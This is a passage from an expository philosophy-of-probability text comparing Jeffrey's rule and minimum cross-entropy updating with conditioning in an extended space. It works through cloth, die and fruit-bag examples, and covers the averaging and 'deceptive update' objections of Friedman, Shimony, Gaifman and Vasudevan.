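A truthful jailer can say "B will die" only in states where it is true, but "The cloth is green with probability 0.8" doesn't rule out any state. Grünwald and Halpern therefore require accuracy instead of truth. A report is accurate if its stated probabilities are correct given that the informant makes it. For example, if a weather forecaster is accurate, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

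Someone reading a medical test in the dark can easily fail to meet this requirement. In the earlier example, a reader who says "80%" after every glimpse that favours a positive result by 4 to 1 is right only about a fifth of the time, so neither rule should take 0.8 as its input.

If the report is accurate, any remaining error comes from how the agent fills in the probabilities that the report leaves open.

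### The condition for Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule keeps the old ratio between the probabilities of any two states in the same cell. As with conditioning on an event, this is right only if the report was equally likely in both states. Accuracy already guarantees the cells' total probabilities, so Jeffrey's rule is correct exactly when, within each cell, the report is equally likely in every state. The report's likelihood can differ between cells, and must differ if the report is to change the cells' probabilities. When one cell gets probability 1, this condition is coarsening at random.

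Suppose a buyer looks at a cloth by candlelight. The buyer gives green a probability of 0.8 if the cloth looks green and 0.2 if it looks blue. The table compares two ways the cloth's apparent color could depend on its actual color.

| | Green wool | Green cotton | Blue wool | Blue cotton | Total wool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chance of looking green, fabric irrelevant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
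| Posterior if it looks green | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Chance of looking green, green wool always looks blue | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Posterior if it looks green | 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Jeffrey's rule gives wool a probability of 0.28, which is right if the fabric doesn't affect how each color looks. If green wool always looks blue, the right probability is 0.12. The buyer's 0.8 is accurate in both cases.

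Grünwald and Halpern describe a mechanism that always satisfies the condition. It first chooses a report, then a cell with the probabilities stated in the report, and then a state within that cell in the prior's proportions. Here it would toss a fair coin to choose between 0.8 and 0.2 for green, draw a colour with that probability, and make the cloth wool with probability one fifth if it is green and three fifths if it is blue. In a real shop the cloth exists before anyone looks at it, but the mechanism gives each pair of cloth and look the same probability as in the case where fabric is irrelevant. For any list of reports about one partition, and any frequencies of those reports, the mechanism produces a prior and a protocol for which Jeffrey's rule is always right.

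The condition is harder to satisfy when the reports concern different partitions. Suppose colour and fabric are independent in the prior, with green and wool at 0.5 each, and the only possible reports are "green has probability 0.8" and "wool has probability 0.8". Jeffrey's rule raises green to 0.8 after the first report and leaves it at 0.5 after the second. The average is above the prior value of 0.5, so no protocol makes the rule right for both reports.

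This argument uses the averaging requirement. Posteriors that fail it can't have come from any protocol, but meeting it doesn't show that they fit the actual protocol. If green wool always looks blue, Jeffrey's rule still gives wool a probability of 0.28 after one look and 0.52 after the other. These average to the prior's 0.40, although the right answers are 0.12 and 0.68. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, explains the asymmetry with a short proof of an equivalence that van Fraassen and Halpern also prove. If the possible posteriors average back to the prior, we can construct a protocol that produces them by drawing a posterior according to its weight and then drawing a state from that posterior. If they don't, no such protocol exists, even one involving facts that the agent could not put into words. Huttegger takes this failure as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that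 the change of opinion did not come from learning.

### Two overlapping events

For minimum cross-entropy, Grünwald and Halpern consider the simplest case that Jeffrey's rule can't handle, in which the informant gives probabilities for two overlapping events, A and B, and only two reports are possible.

Suppose the four cells (both, A only, B only and neither) are equally likely, and the informant says either that A and B each have probability 0.8 or that each has probability 0.2. The two reports must be equally likely for A's probability to average to its prior of 0.5. The rule gives "both" a probability of 0.64 after the first report and 0.04 after the second. These average to 0.34, but they would have to average to the prior of 0.25 if both were correct, so no protocol makes the rule right for both reports.

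This example is a slightly unfair test of the rule. Two events with probability 0.8 must overlap with probability at least 0.6, so after accurate reports the average for "both" would be at least 0.30 under any rule. The agent's prior is already inconsistent with an informant who gives only these two reports and gives them accurately. Changing the figures to 0.7 and 0.3 removes this problem.

| | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
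|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rule, after "0.7 each" | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Rule, after "0.3 each" | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Average of the rule's answers | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| An accurate protocol: chance of "0.7 each" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Correct posterior after "0.7 each" | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Correct posterior after "0.3 each" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

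We now have an accurate protocol, and the rule's answers don't match it. Other accurate protocols give "both" a probability from 0.40 to 0.50 after the first report, but the two correct answers always add up to 0.50. The rule's answers add up to 0.58, so either could be right by itself, but they can't both be right, just as the prisoner's 1/2 could be right for one name but not for the other.

The trouble arises because A and B are independent under the prior, and the rule keeps them independent after each report. If one report makes both more likely and the other makes both less likely, an agent who has not yet heard the report should regard each event as evidence for the other, which contradicts their independence under the prior.

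Changing the prior does not make the average of the rule's answers match it. If the agent starts "both" at 0.29, the average of the rule's earlier answers, the events are positively associated. The rule preserves that association and now gives "both" about 0.52 and 0.12, which average to 0.32. The average is higher than the starting probability whatever association the agent starts with, unless A and B always occur together.

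### The theorem

Grünwald and Halpern prove that this failure is general. They assume that all four cells have positive prior probability, that the informant sometimes gives each of the two reports, and that every stated figure is strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the rule can match conditioning in the extended space for both reports only if each report reduces to a Jeffrey update.

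This follows from the form of the update. The rule multiplies a cell's prior probability by u if A holds and by v if B holds, so by uv if both hold and by 1 if neither does, and then rescales. Suppose we weight each report by its probability divided by its rescaling total. For the posteriors to average back to the prior, these weights must add up to 1 (from the "neither" cell), and the weighted averages of u, v and uv must all be 1. The average of uv then equals the product of the averages of u and v, so u and v are uncorrelated across the reports. With only two reports, this requires one of the factors, say v, to be the same for both, and therefore equal to 1. The rule then changes the probability of A, and the probability of B changes only as a result, which is Jeffrey's rule on the partition into A and not-A.

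Grünwald and Halpern call a report Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its two figures makes the other hold too. With four equally likely cells, "A has 0.8 and B has 0.5" is Jeffrey-like, because raising A to 0.8 leaves B at 0.5. With the earlier prior in which A and B are associated (0.4 for both, 0.1 for each alone and 0.4 for neither), raising A to 0.8 takes B to 0.68, so the Jeffrey-like report is "0.8 and 0.68".

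For a given prior, such reports have measure zero. We can plot each possible report as a point in a square, with the figure for A on one axis and the figure for B on the other. In an update on A, the figure for A determines the figure for B, so the reports that reduce to such an update lie on a line. The reports that reduce to an update on B lie on another line. Two lines have no area, so a report drawn at random from the square would almost certainly fall on neither.

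However, informants don't draw their reports at random. An informant who shares the agent's prior and has learned something only about A will always report a point on the first line. But then the agent could have worked out the figure for B from the figure for A using only Jeffrey's rule.

The table sets out the conditions for each kind of report.

| What the informant reports | Possible reports | Rule | When it matches conditioning in the extended space |
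|---|---|---|---|
| An event | None overlap | Conditioning | Always |
| An event | Any | Conditioning | The report is equally likely in every state compatible with it |
| Probabilities for a partition | Any | Jeffrey's rule | Within each cell, the report is equally likely in every state |
| Probabilities for two overlapping events | Exactly two | Minimum cross-entropy | Only if both reports reduce to Jeffrey's rule on the same event, and its condition holds |

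In their summary, Grünwald and Halpern require only that both reports be Jeffrey-like, but the reports must also concern the same event. For example, if events A and B divide the space into four equally likely cells, a report that gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 and a report that gives them 0.5 and 0.2 are both Jeffrey-like. But the first report raises the probability of A and the second leaves it unchanged, so the average over the two reports can't equal A's prior probability of 0.5.

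Teddy Seidenfeld proved a similar theorem in 1986 for reports of conditional probabilities, like the one Judy heard, and Philip Dawid later generalised it.

### One report, or more than two

The theorem concerns a pair of reports. A single report almost never gives grounds for objecting to an update. Diaconis and Zabell showed, in a result Huttegger builds on, that any change of opinion over a finite list of possibilities can come from conditioning in some larger space, as long as the change doesn't raise a probability from zero.

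If an informant reports that A and B each have probability 0.8, the rule gives a probability of 0.64 that both hold. That is exactly right if the informant always gives this report when both events hold, a quarter of the time when only one holds, and a sixteenth of the time when neither does. This procedure doesn't satisfy a condition like the one for Jeffrey's rule, because among the states where A holds, the report is four times as likely if B holds too. Grünwald and Halpern note that their condition has no obvious counterpart for minimum cross-entropy.

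With more than two possible reports, the rule can be right every time. Suppose that the four cells are equally likely and that A and B each have their own instrument, which reads "high" with probability 0.8 if its event holds and 0.2 if it doesn't. The instruments err independently. The agent hears one of four equally likely reports, each of which gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 or 0.2. The rule then gives "both" a probability of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.04, depending on the report. All four answers are correct, and they average to the prior probability of 0.25.

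The match depends on the frequencies of the reports. If the instruments agreed 60% of the time instead of half the time, with high and low readings still equally common, the rule's answers for "both" would average about 0.27. More generally, Grünwald and Halpern prove in an earlier version of their paper that, for a fixed list of reports about overlapping events, the combinations of frequencies at which the rule can match conditioning have measure zero. Jeffrey's rule can match conditioning at any frequencies when all the reports concern the same partition.

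The exceptions are mathematically isolated cases, but separate instruments for separate events are common, and they produce exactly the frequencies that the rule needs. The theorems therefore give little idea of how often the rule would go wrong in practice, which depends on how informants get their information. Another exception is a report of the average of a large number of trials, for which the rule gives nearly the same result as conditioning.

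### Conditioning as the standard

All of these results count a rule as right if it agrees with conditioning in the extended space. Some defenders of maximum entropy reject that standard, including Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*. He holds that where the two methods disagree, conditioning is wrong. On his view, an agent forms a new opinion from the total evidence, staying as close to the uniform distribution as that evidence allows, rather than revising the old opinion. The old probability of 0.25 for "both" then reflected only a lack of evidence, so later opinions need not average back to it.

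This reply is reasonable if the agent knew nothing about A and B, but less convincing if 0.25 is a known frequency. Suppose records show that A and B occur together on a quarter of all occasions, and that the informant's two reports, "0.7 each" and "0.3 each", are accurate and equally common. An agent who follows the rule on the four cells will expect both events on 49% of the occasions with the first report and 9% of those with the second. That is 29% overall, which contradicts the recorded 25% whatever one thinks of conditioning. Williamson requires degrees of belief to fit known frequencies, so he would presumably want the agent to include the records as a constraint.

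The agent can do so by listing all eight pairs of a report and a cell. If the agent starts by treating the pairs as equally likely, then requires the four cells to have probability 1/4 each and the two reports to be accurate and equally common, the rule gives "both" a probability of 0.45 after the first report and 0.05 after the second. These answers match those of the accurate protocol in the table and average to 0.25. But the agent has to know what the other report would have been. Otherwise, the agent has only the four cells to work with, and the rule gives 0.49. At least one accurate protocol makes that figure correct, but the agent can't tell whether the informant is using it.

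## Updates whose direction is known in advance

Before the trouble with reports about overlapping events was found, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found a similar fault in how the rule handles averages, in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971). Their example was the energy of a physical system, but a die with three faces shows the same fault.

### A die with three values

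Suppose the die shows one, two or three spots, the agent gives each a probability of 1/3, and someone is about to announce the die's average. By the general form of the update, the probability of two spots becomes

1 / ( exp(−t) + 1 + exp(t) ),

where t is zero if the average is 2, positive if it is higher and negative if it is lower. The numbers exp(t) and exp(−t) always add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when t is zero. So the probability of two spots never exceeds 1/3, and it falls for every average except 2.

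| Average learned | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.2 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.438 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| 2.8 | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the averaging requirement, the prior 1/3 must be a weighted average of the possible figures in the "Two" column. Since none of them is above 1/3, all the weight must go on an average of 2, so the agent would have to be certain of the average before hearing it. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, gives the physical version, in which someone who knows only a system's energy levels would have to be sure that its surroundings were infinitely hot.

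This happens because, as t rises, the probability of a face grows if the face has more spots than the current average and shrinks if it has fewer, so it peaks when the average equals the face's own number. For two spots, that peak is at the prior's average. A die that always lands on two also averages 2, but hearing "the average is 2" leaves the agent at 1/3. So no average the agent hears could strengthen a suspicion that the die favours two.

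### Quantities with three or more values

The 1971 argument applied only when one of the values equals the prior average, so it did not cover an ordinary die, whose prior average is 3.5. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this condition with a short proof that works for any quantity with at least three values.

The update multiplies the prior probability of each possibility x by exp( t f(x) ) / Z. Plotted against the value of f, this factor is a curve that bends upward everywhere, unless t is zero, when it is flat at 1. If we average these curves over every mean of f the agent might hear, weighting each by its probability, the result also bends upward unless t is certain to be zero. But if the posteriors average back to the prior, the averaged factor must equal 1 at every value of f, and a curve that bends upward can reach the same height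 at most twice. So if f takes three or more values, the agent must be certain that t is zero. Shimony's proof is for a uniform prior, but the same reasoning works for any prior that gives each value some probability.

The problem does not arise when the quantity has only two values, because the average then fixes the probability of each value. The rule therefore reduces to Jeffrey's rule, and the possible posteriors can lie on both sides of the prior.

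Reversing the order of the two distributions, which kept Judy's probability of Red unchanged, doesn't help here. For an average of 2.5, minimising D(P,Q) gives two spots a probability of about 0.226, even lower than 0.268.

### Must the agent be sure of the average?

Some early defenders accepted the conclusion and denied that it was absurd. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, point out that "the average is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer one value to another" lead to the same distribution, and conclude that they mean the same thing. Friedman replies that only someone who already accepts the rule would think so, since the first statement reports a discovery about the die and the second reports that nobody has made one. He adds that the difficulty is that the probability of the middle value can go down but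 can't go up, not that the two statements match.

D. Gage and D. Hestenes argued that the background information does fix the average, because the uniform distribution has an average of 2. Friedman replied that they had confused the agent's estimate of the average with certainty that the estimate is right. If the two were the same, no evidence could change an expected value.

The physicist Arthur Hobson offered a fuller defence, which Shimony's paper answers. Hobson applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of tosses. This makes every sequence equally likely, so the tosses are independent and the agent can be practically certain that the long-run average of a six-sided die will be 3.5. If the die turns out to be weighted, the agent was practically certain of something false, which can happen to anyone with incomplete data.

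Shimony asks where such an agent thinks the die's centre of mass is. A centre of mass near one face favours the opposite face, so for most positions inside the die the average is not 3.5. An agent certain of 3.5 must give all those positions together a probability of zero, which is a strong opinion for someone who claims to know nothing about how the die is weighted. Shimony also recalls that, for inductive reasoning, Carnap had rejected the distribution in which the tosses are independent. Under that distribution, a thousand sixes in a row would leave the probability of another six at 1/6.

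Friedman grants that no finite amount of evidence fixes an average at a single number, so the agent might learn only that it lies within certain limits. Even then, the probability of two spots can't rise. If 2 lies within the limits, the rule changes nothing. If both limits lie above 2, the rule sets the average to the lower limit.

### Whether an average has a probability

Friedman and Shimony had mentioned another solution, which was to deny that the agent has any probability for "the average is 2.5". They thought this promising but wanted criteria for deciding when a proposition can have a reasonable degree of belief. Jaynes (1978), in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, agreed that such a probability can't be well defined but saw no need for criteria, because one only had to define the propositions and the list of possibilities as carefully as in any other application of probability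 theory. If the listed possibilities are the faces, a statement about the distribution over them isn't an event, so it has no probability.

This reply stops the argument, because the averaging requirement needs weights and an agent with no probabilities for the averages can't supply them. It is convincing when the agent has no opinion about what the average might be. But suppose a factory makes equal numbers of dice that average 1.5 and dice that average 2.5, and the agent has one of its dice, picked at random. Anyone would give the two kinds equal probability. The rule gives two spots a probability of 0.268 in both cases, so the agent can't keep 1/3 as its prior for two spots and also plan to follow the rule.

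In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) uses the three-sided die to argue that the paradox confuses two kinds of ignorance. An agent who knows nothing about the die has no reason to single out the average number of spots. If we renumber the faces so that one counts as 2, two as 3 and three as 1, the same argument shows that the probability of one spot, rather than two, can never rise. This agent should ignore the unknown average and keep 1/3 for each face. An agent who knows that the average number of spots is the quantity that matters for this die has real information, even before learning its value, and should already give two a probability below 1/3.

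For the factory's dice this gives a sensible prior, the average of the rows for 1.5 and 2.5, which is 0.366 for one spot, 0.268 for two and 0.366 for three. But if the agent learns that the average is 2.5 and applies the rule to that prior, the probability of two drops again, to about 0.219. Lowering the prior probability of two further doesn't solve the problem, because Shimony's argument applies to the new prior too. The agent can avoid this only by calculating each new opinion from the uniform distribution and ignoring the opinion they actually hold. Caticha says the distinctions carry over to updating from any prior, but this way of resolving the paradox doesn't.

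### Deceptive updates

Jaynes could refuse to assign probabilities to constraints, so Gaifman and Vasudevan looked for an objection that doesn't require them. They call an update rule deceptive, for a given prior and family of constraints, if some event's probability falls whenever a constraint changes the prior. For constraints on the average roll of the three-sided die, that event is "two spots".

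Their agent, Ann, knows that if learning the die's average changes her probability for two spots, the change will be downward. The average is already written on a piece of paper, and she only has to look. If she thinks there is a real possibility that looking will change her opinion, she must already think two spots less likely than 1/3. If she thinks the possibility can be ignored, she has no reason to look. We can find out which she thinks by asking whether she would pay anything to see the paper. She needs to admit only that she might learn something, without assigning a probability to any particular average.

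Gaifman and Vasudevan also put the point as a pair of bets that Ann's commitments oblige her to accept:

- Before looking, she stakes $1 on two spots at odds of 2 to 1, which are fair at 1/3.
- After looking, she stakes $2 against two spots, at whatever odds her new probability makes fair.

She never comes out ahead on the two bets combined. If two comes up, she wins $2 on the first bet and loses $2 on the second. If it doesn't, she loses $1 on the first, and what she wins on the second depends on the average. At an average of 2 she wins $1 and breaks even. At 2.5 she wins about 73 cents and is down about 27 cents, and at 3 she wins nothing and is down $1.

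With different stakes, Ann would be certain to lose money whenever her opinion changes. Before looking, she would pay 33.3 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if two comes up. After hearing that the average is 2.5, she would sell it for 26.8 cents, losing about 6.6 cents however the die lands.

She could avoid all this by refusing to think about how the paper might change her opinions. Gaifman and Vasudevan allow that this might be a useful working method, but they deny that the resulting numbers would be her degrees of belief, since a moment's reflection can change real beliefs.

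### Which constraints are deceptive

New probabilities for the cells of a partition cause no difficulty, because they can raise or lower the probability of any cell. But whenever the reported probability of B given A differs from the old one, the probability of A falls, as Judy's probability of Red did. Seidenfeld proved this in an appendix to the 1987 revision of *Entropy and Uncertainty*, assuming that A was neither certain nor impossible and that B is true in only part of A. Grünwald and Halpern point to similar results that Dawid published in 2001.

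In Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof, as in Judy's case, a small cut in the probability of A adds less to the distance from the prior than it removes by giving less weight to the change of opinion within A. The proof doesn't use the logarithm, so it also applies to the chi-squared measure, which gave Red 0.444. It doesn't apply to D(P,Q), which leaves the probability of A unchanged.

Ordinary conditioning on the naive space can also be deceptive. When prisoner A conditions this way, his probability of dying falls whichever name he hears.

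When an update fixes an average, the direction of change is known in advance for some events but not others. Gaifman and Vasudevan show that, from a uniform prior, an event's probability can fall in every update only if the quantity has the same average within the event as it has overall. Otherwise a small shift of the overall average towards the event's own average would raise the event's probability. They also show that the probability of an event that meets this condition always falls if the event consists of all the possibilities whose values lie within some range, provided that it leaves something out. With an ordinary die, the probability of a four rises from 0.167 to 0.174 when the average is set to 4. But "three or four" and "two to five" both have an average of 3.5, the same as the whole die, so their probabilities fall whatever the new average is.

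For some quantities, no event is certain to lose probability. One example is the number of spots on a die whose sixth face has eight spots, because no smaller group of faces has the same average as all six. Gaifman and Vasudevan's example gives the sixth face seven spots, which is a mistake. The faces with two, four and five spots then average 11/3, the same as the whole die, and their total probability falls below 1/2 in every update that changes the expected number of spots, even though the three values don't form an unbroken range.

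Shimony's theorem still applies to the die with eight spots, so the posteriors can't average back to the prior. Gaifman and Vasudevan conclude that deceptiveness is the more serious fault, since an agent who has no probabilities for the constraints can dismiss a failure of averaging. But the difference is smaller than they suggest once Ann can bet on several outcomes at the same time.

Ann has a die with three equally likely faces, numbered 1, 2 and 4. No event is bound to lose probability when she learns the die's average, and the probability of the face numbered 2 rises slightly, to 0.346, if the average is 2. But suppose a gamble pays her $2 if the die shows 1, pays her $1 if it shows 4, and costs her $3 if it shows 2. The gamble is worth nothing under her prior, about 5 cents after she learns that the average is 2, and about 16 cents after she learns that it is 3. The upward bend in Shimony's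 proof implies that any news of the average that changes her probabilities will raise the gamble's value. Before such news, Ann would take the other side of the gamble for nothing, knowing that she would later pay something to get out of it, such as 16 cents if the average is 3. The same construction works for any quantity with three or more values, and it doesn't require a probability for any constraint.

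### Bets at different times

Many philosophers distrust arguments of this kind because Ann bets at two different times. They think rationality requires a person's opinions to be coherent at any one time but doesn't forbid changing them. Someone who bets today and again tomorrow may lose money simply because they learned something in between.

Gaifman and Vasudevan give two answers. They treat the update as a default, so Ann follows her rule unless she can point to something relevant that she learned besides the constraint. The mere passing of time doesn't count. The second bet is then called off whenever she has such a reason. They also rebuild the argument with bets that Ann places all at once, before she looks at the paper. She bets on two spots unconditionally and against two spots twice, with one of these bets called off unless the average is 2 and the other called off if it is 2. The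 odds on this last bet reflect the lower probability she knows she will have. As before, she can lose but can't gain.

The second answer depends on a principle connecting the two times. If Ann's rule would give two spots a probability of at most 0.3 for some group of averages, she must be willing now to bet at those odds, conditional on the average being in that group. A critic who thinks that present opinions place no limits on future ones can also reject this principle. But that position is hard for a defender of minimum cross-entropy updating to take, because the rule is meant to make the prior limit the posterior, and Ann is only taking seriously a plan that follows from the rule.

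The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a different defence in *Updating, Supposing, and MAXENT* (1987). He distinguished learning that a constraint holds from supposing that it does. He thought that maximum entropy fails the standards of coherence over time as a rule for learning, but that it is much more reasonable as a rule for moving from one set of objective chances to another under a supposition.

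Suppose an engineer knows that the three-sided die is fair and asks what its chances would be if it were altered, as little as possible, to average 2.5. The chance of a two would be 0.268, and it would be the same if the die were altered to average 1.5. Every such alteration lowers the chance of a two. This is not a problem, because the engineer still believes that the die is fair. The alterations are not competing answers to a question the engineer is trying to settle, so the chances they produce don't have to average back to the original 1/3.

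Skyrms's distinction answers every version of the objection, including the one about Ann's bets, but accepting it means conceding that the rule isn't a general method for learning. Judy can't use the rule, because she has actually received the officer's message.

### Choosing a first distribution

Another defence limits the rule to choosing a prior. On Gaifman and Vasudevan's reading, Jaynes meant that an agent should choose a prior by maximum entropy and then condition on events in the usual way. If the evidence later shows that the prior left out some influence on the outcome, the agent discards that prior and chooses a new one under new constraints. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) makes the same division, in which information about averages restricts the prior and direct observations change the posterior in the usual way.

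Ann lost money on her bets because her new opinion disagreed with an earlier one. This reason for losing money doesn't apply to an agent who has no earlier opinion.

Gaifman and Vasudevan reply with the example of a bag of apples and pears, some of each expensive and some not. Abe has no opinion yet about which fruit will come out of the bag. He is about to learn what share of the apples are expensive, and will then use maximum entropy to form an opinion. The arithmetic is the same as in Judy's case, with apples in place of Red. If three quarters of the apples are expensive, he will give an apple a probability of 0.467, and any share other than one half will put that probability below 1/2. So before he hears the figure, Abe can work out that he will prefer a bet on a pear to a bet on an apple, or be indifferent if the share is one half, merely because someone is going to tell him what share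 of the apples are expensive.

Suppose he can choose which ratio to hear. If he asks about pears instead and learns that three quarters of them are expensive, the probability of an apple will be 0.533. No answer to either question would reverse the direction of its update, so he can choose which fruit he will consider more likely by choosing which one to ask about, even though the bag is the same. Gaifman and Vasudevan call a rule that allows this "shifty".

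Their explanation is that the rule chooses the probabilities that make the news matter as little as possible. A ratio among apples matters less if there are few apples, so Abe ends up believing that there are fewer. They consider whether the fault lies in leaving out some of what Abe knows, since Paris insists that the constraints must include all of it. Abe might wonder how anyone learned the ratio, and think that apples are easier to count when there are few of them, which would be a reason to expect fewer apples. But speculation about where a piece of news came from has to stop at some point.

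Averages can cause the same problem. If the rule is used to choose a first distribution for an ordinary die from its average number of spots, "two to five" gets a probability of at most 2/3, whatever the average. Suppose we relabel faces one to six as 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, and use the average of the labels instead. Faces one and six now have the middle labels, 4 and 3. Their combined probability is at most 1/3, so "two to five" gets at least 2/3.

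Jaynes had an answer for dice, based on how they are made. The maker hollows out the spots, so a face with more spots is lighter than the one opposite. Three and four differ by one spot, two and five by three, and one and six by five. Jaynes reasoned that the differences in probability between opposite faces should be in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, so the probabilities change steadily with the number of spots. The number of spots is therefore the physically important quantity, whereas the relabelled numbers correspond to nothing in the die. Further assumptions about how the maker shaped the die led him to expect one and six to gain probability at the expense of the faces between them. Someone who knows all this should already give "two to five" a probability of at most 2/3, so the known direction of the update no longer conflicts with what they believe beforehand.

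Gaifman and Vasudevan accept this answer, and it seems right, but it demands a lot of the agent, who must know enough about the process to say which quantity matters before learning its value. Jaynes often knew this because much of his work was in physics, where theory explains why the average energy is the quantity to fix. Abe knows only that the bag contains four kinds of fruit, and nothing about how it was filled favours a question about apples over one about pears.

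## Assumptions under which the rule agrees with conditioning

The average that Jaynes's camera recorded is an event in the space of toss sequences, so an agent who assigns probabilities to the sequences can condition on it. If the agent believes the tosses are independent and each face has probability 1/6, conditioning gives almost the same probabilities for one toss as minimum cross-entropy updating. Van Campenhout and Cover prove in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (1981) that the two answers converge as the number of tosses grows.

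### An average of many tosses

Suppose the agent learns that four tosses of a fair die averaged 4.5, so they added up to 18. Of the 80 equally likely sequences with that total, 25 begin with a six and 3 begin with a one, so the first toss was a six with probability 25/80 and a one with probability 3/80. The table gives the results of conditioning on the same average for longer sequences.

| Number of tosses | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
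|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 0.241 | 0.346 |
| Minimum cross-entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

This is because some mixtures of faces can occur in many more orders than others. Four tosses can total 18 as 6, 5, 4 and 3, which have 24 possible orders, or as 5, 5, 4 and 4, which have only 6. For n tosses of a fair die, the probability that the faces appear with frequencies Q is roughly exp(−n D(Q,P)), where P is the fair distribution. So among frequencies that average 4.5, those with the least relative entropy to P are the most likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The straight-line distribution from the earlier comparison has a relative entropy only 0.018 above the minimum, but over 1,000 tosses it is tens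 of millions of times less likely than the minimum cross-entropy update.

Van Campenhout and Cover give a shorter proof. They replace the fair die with a loaded one whose probabilities are proportional to exp(tk), where k is the number of spots. This multiplies the probability of every sequence with a given total by the same factor, so once the agent knows the total, the probabilities for the tosses are the same with either die. We can choose t so that the loaded die has an expected value of 4.5. An average of 4.5 is then what the agent would expect, so when there are many tosses, learning it barely changes the probabilities for any one toss. Those probabilities therefore stay close to the loaded die's, which are the minimum cross-entropy probabilities.

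The rule also agrees with conditioning when an agent learns only that the average lies between two bounds. Van Campenhout and Cover review a theorem of Oscar Lanford's showing that if both bounds are above the prior average, the probabilities for one toss approach those for the lower bound. So conditioning on "between 4.5 and 5" gives the same result in the limit as conditioning on 4.5, and the rule also treats the two alike.

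The rule can disagree with conditioning when the agent learns an exact average. Van Campenhout and Cover mention a quantity that takes the values 0, π and 5. Because π is irrational, the average can be exactly π only if every trial gave π. If the three values were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on an average of exactly π makes π certain for each trial, whereas the rule gives it a probability of about 0.34. But if the agent learns only that the average lies in a narrow range just above π, conditioning over many trials also gives about 0.34.

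The theorem's conditions hold best in physics, where there are vast numbers of nearly independent particles and physicists have found out which quantity to average. Van Campenhout and Cover point out that Charles Darwin and Ralph Fowler calculated energy distributions in this way in 1922. In one of Van Campenhout and Cover's own examples, particles have velocities spread evenly over a large range, and the observer learns the average of the squared speed. Each particle's velocity then approximately follows the bell-shaped Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution.

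### What the agent must already believe

The theorem applies to a toss on the film. If the agent is certain that the die is fair, the film gives no information about the next toss, so the probability of a six on that toss is still 1/6. Anyone who uses the rule to predict the next toss needs some other justification.

The agent also has to remain certain that the die is fair despite very strong evidence that it isn't. The probability that a fair die averages 4.5 or more over 1,000 tosses is below 10⁻⁷⁷. An agent who had given even one chance in a billion to the die being loaded would now be practically sure that it was. The rule agrees most closely with conditioning when the number of tosses is large, but that is also when it is hardest to keep assuming the die is fair after seeing an average far from 3.5.

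Suppose instead that the agent starts out thinking that all combinations of a three-sided die's three probabilities are equally likely. If the film shows an average of 2.5, the probability of three spots must exceed that of one spot by 1/2. The combinations that remain possible are spread evenly from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 0, 3/4), and their average is (1/8, 1/4, 5/8).

| Opinion before a long film averaging 2.5 | Toss | One | Two | Three |
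|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die is certainly fair | One on the film | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| The die is certainly fair | The next one | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Every loading is equally likely | Either | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |

The first row gives the rule's answer. *Putting in the Numbers*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, attributes the difference between this answer and the last row to the assumption that the die has definite weights, which the agent treats as events with their own probabilities. The difference is small when the film averages 2.5 but much larger when it averages 2. At 2, the agent who is open to every loading raises the probability of two spots from 1/3 to 1/2, whereas the rule leaves it at 1/3.

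Under some opinions about loadings, conditioning gives the same answer as the rule for the next toss. For example, an agent might be certain that the loading has the exponential form, in which the probability changes by a constant but unknown factor from each face to the next. The average then determines the loading. But this agent gives two spots a probability below 1/3 before seeing the film, as in Caticha's reply to Friedman and Shimony.

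The minimum cross-entropy rule takes a constraint on probabilities as its input, but observations provide only data, which must first be turned into a constraint. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls the method for doing this the constraint rule. The usual method sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification for this is unsatisfactory, and that other constraint rules lead to very different probabilities.

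The problem is clearest with a single toss. If the die lands six, the observed average is 6, and the usual constraint rule makes the agent certain of a six. Certainty is correct for the toss that has just landed, but it is absurd to be certain that the next toss will also be a six.

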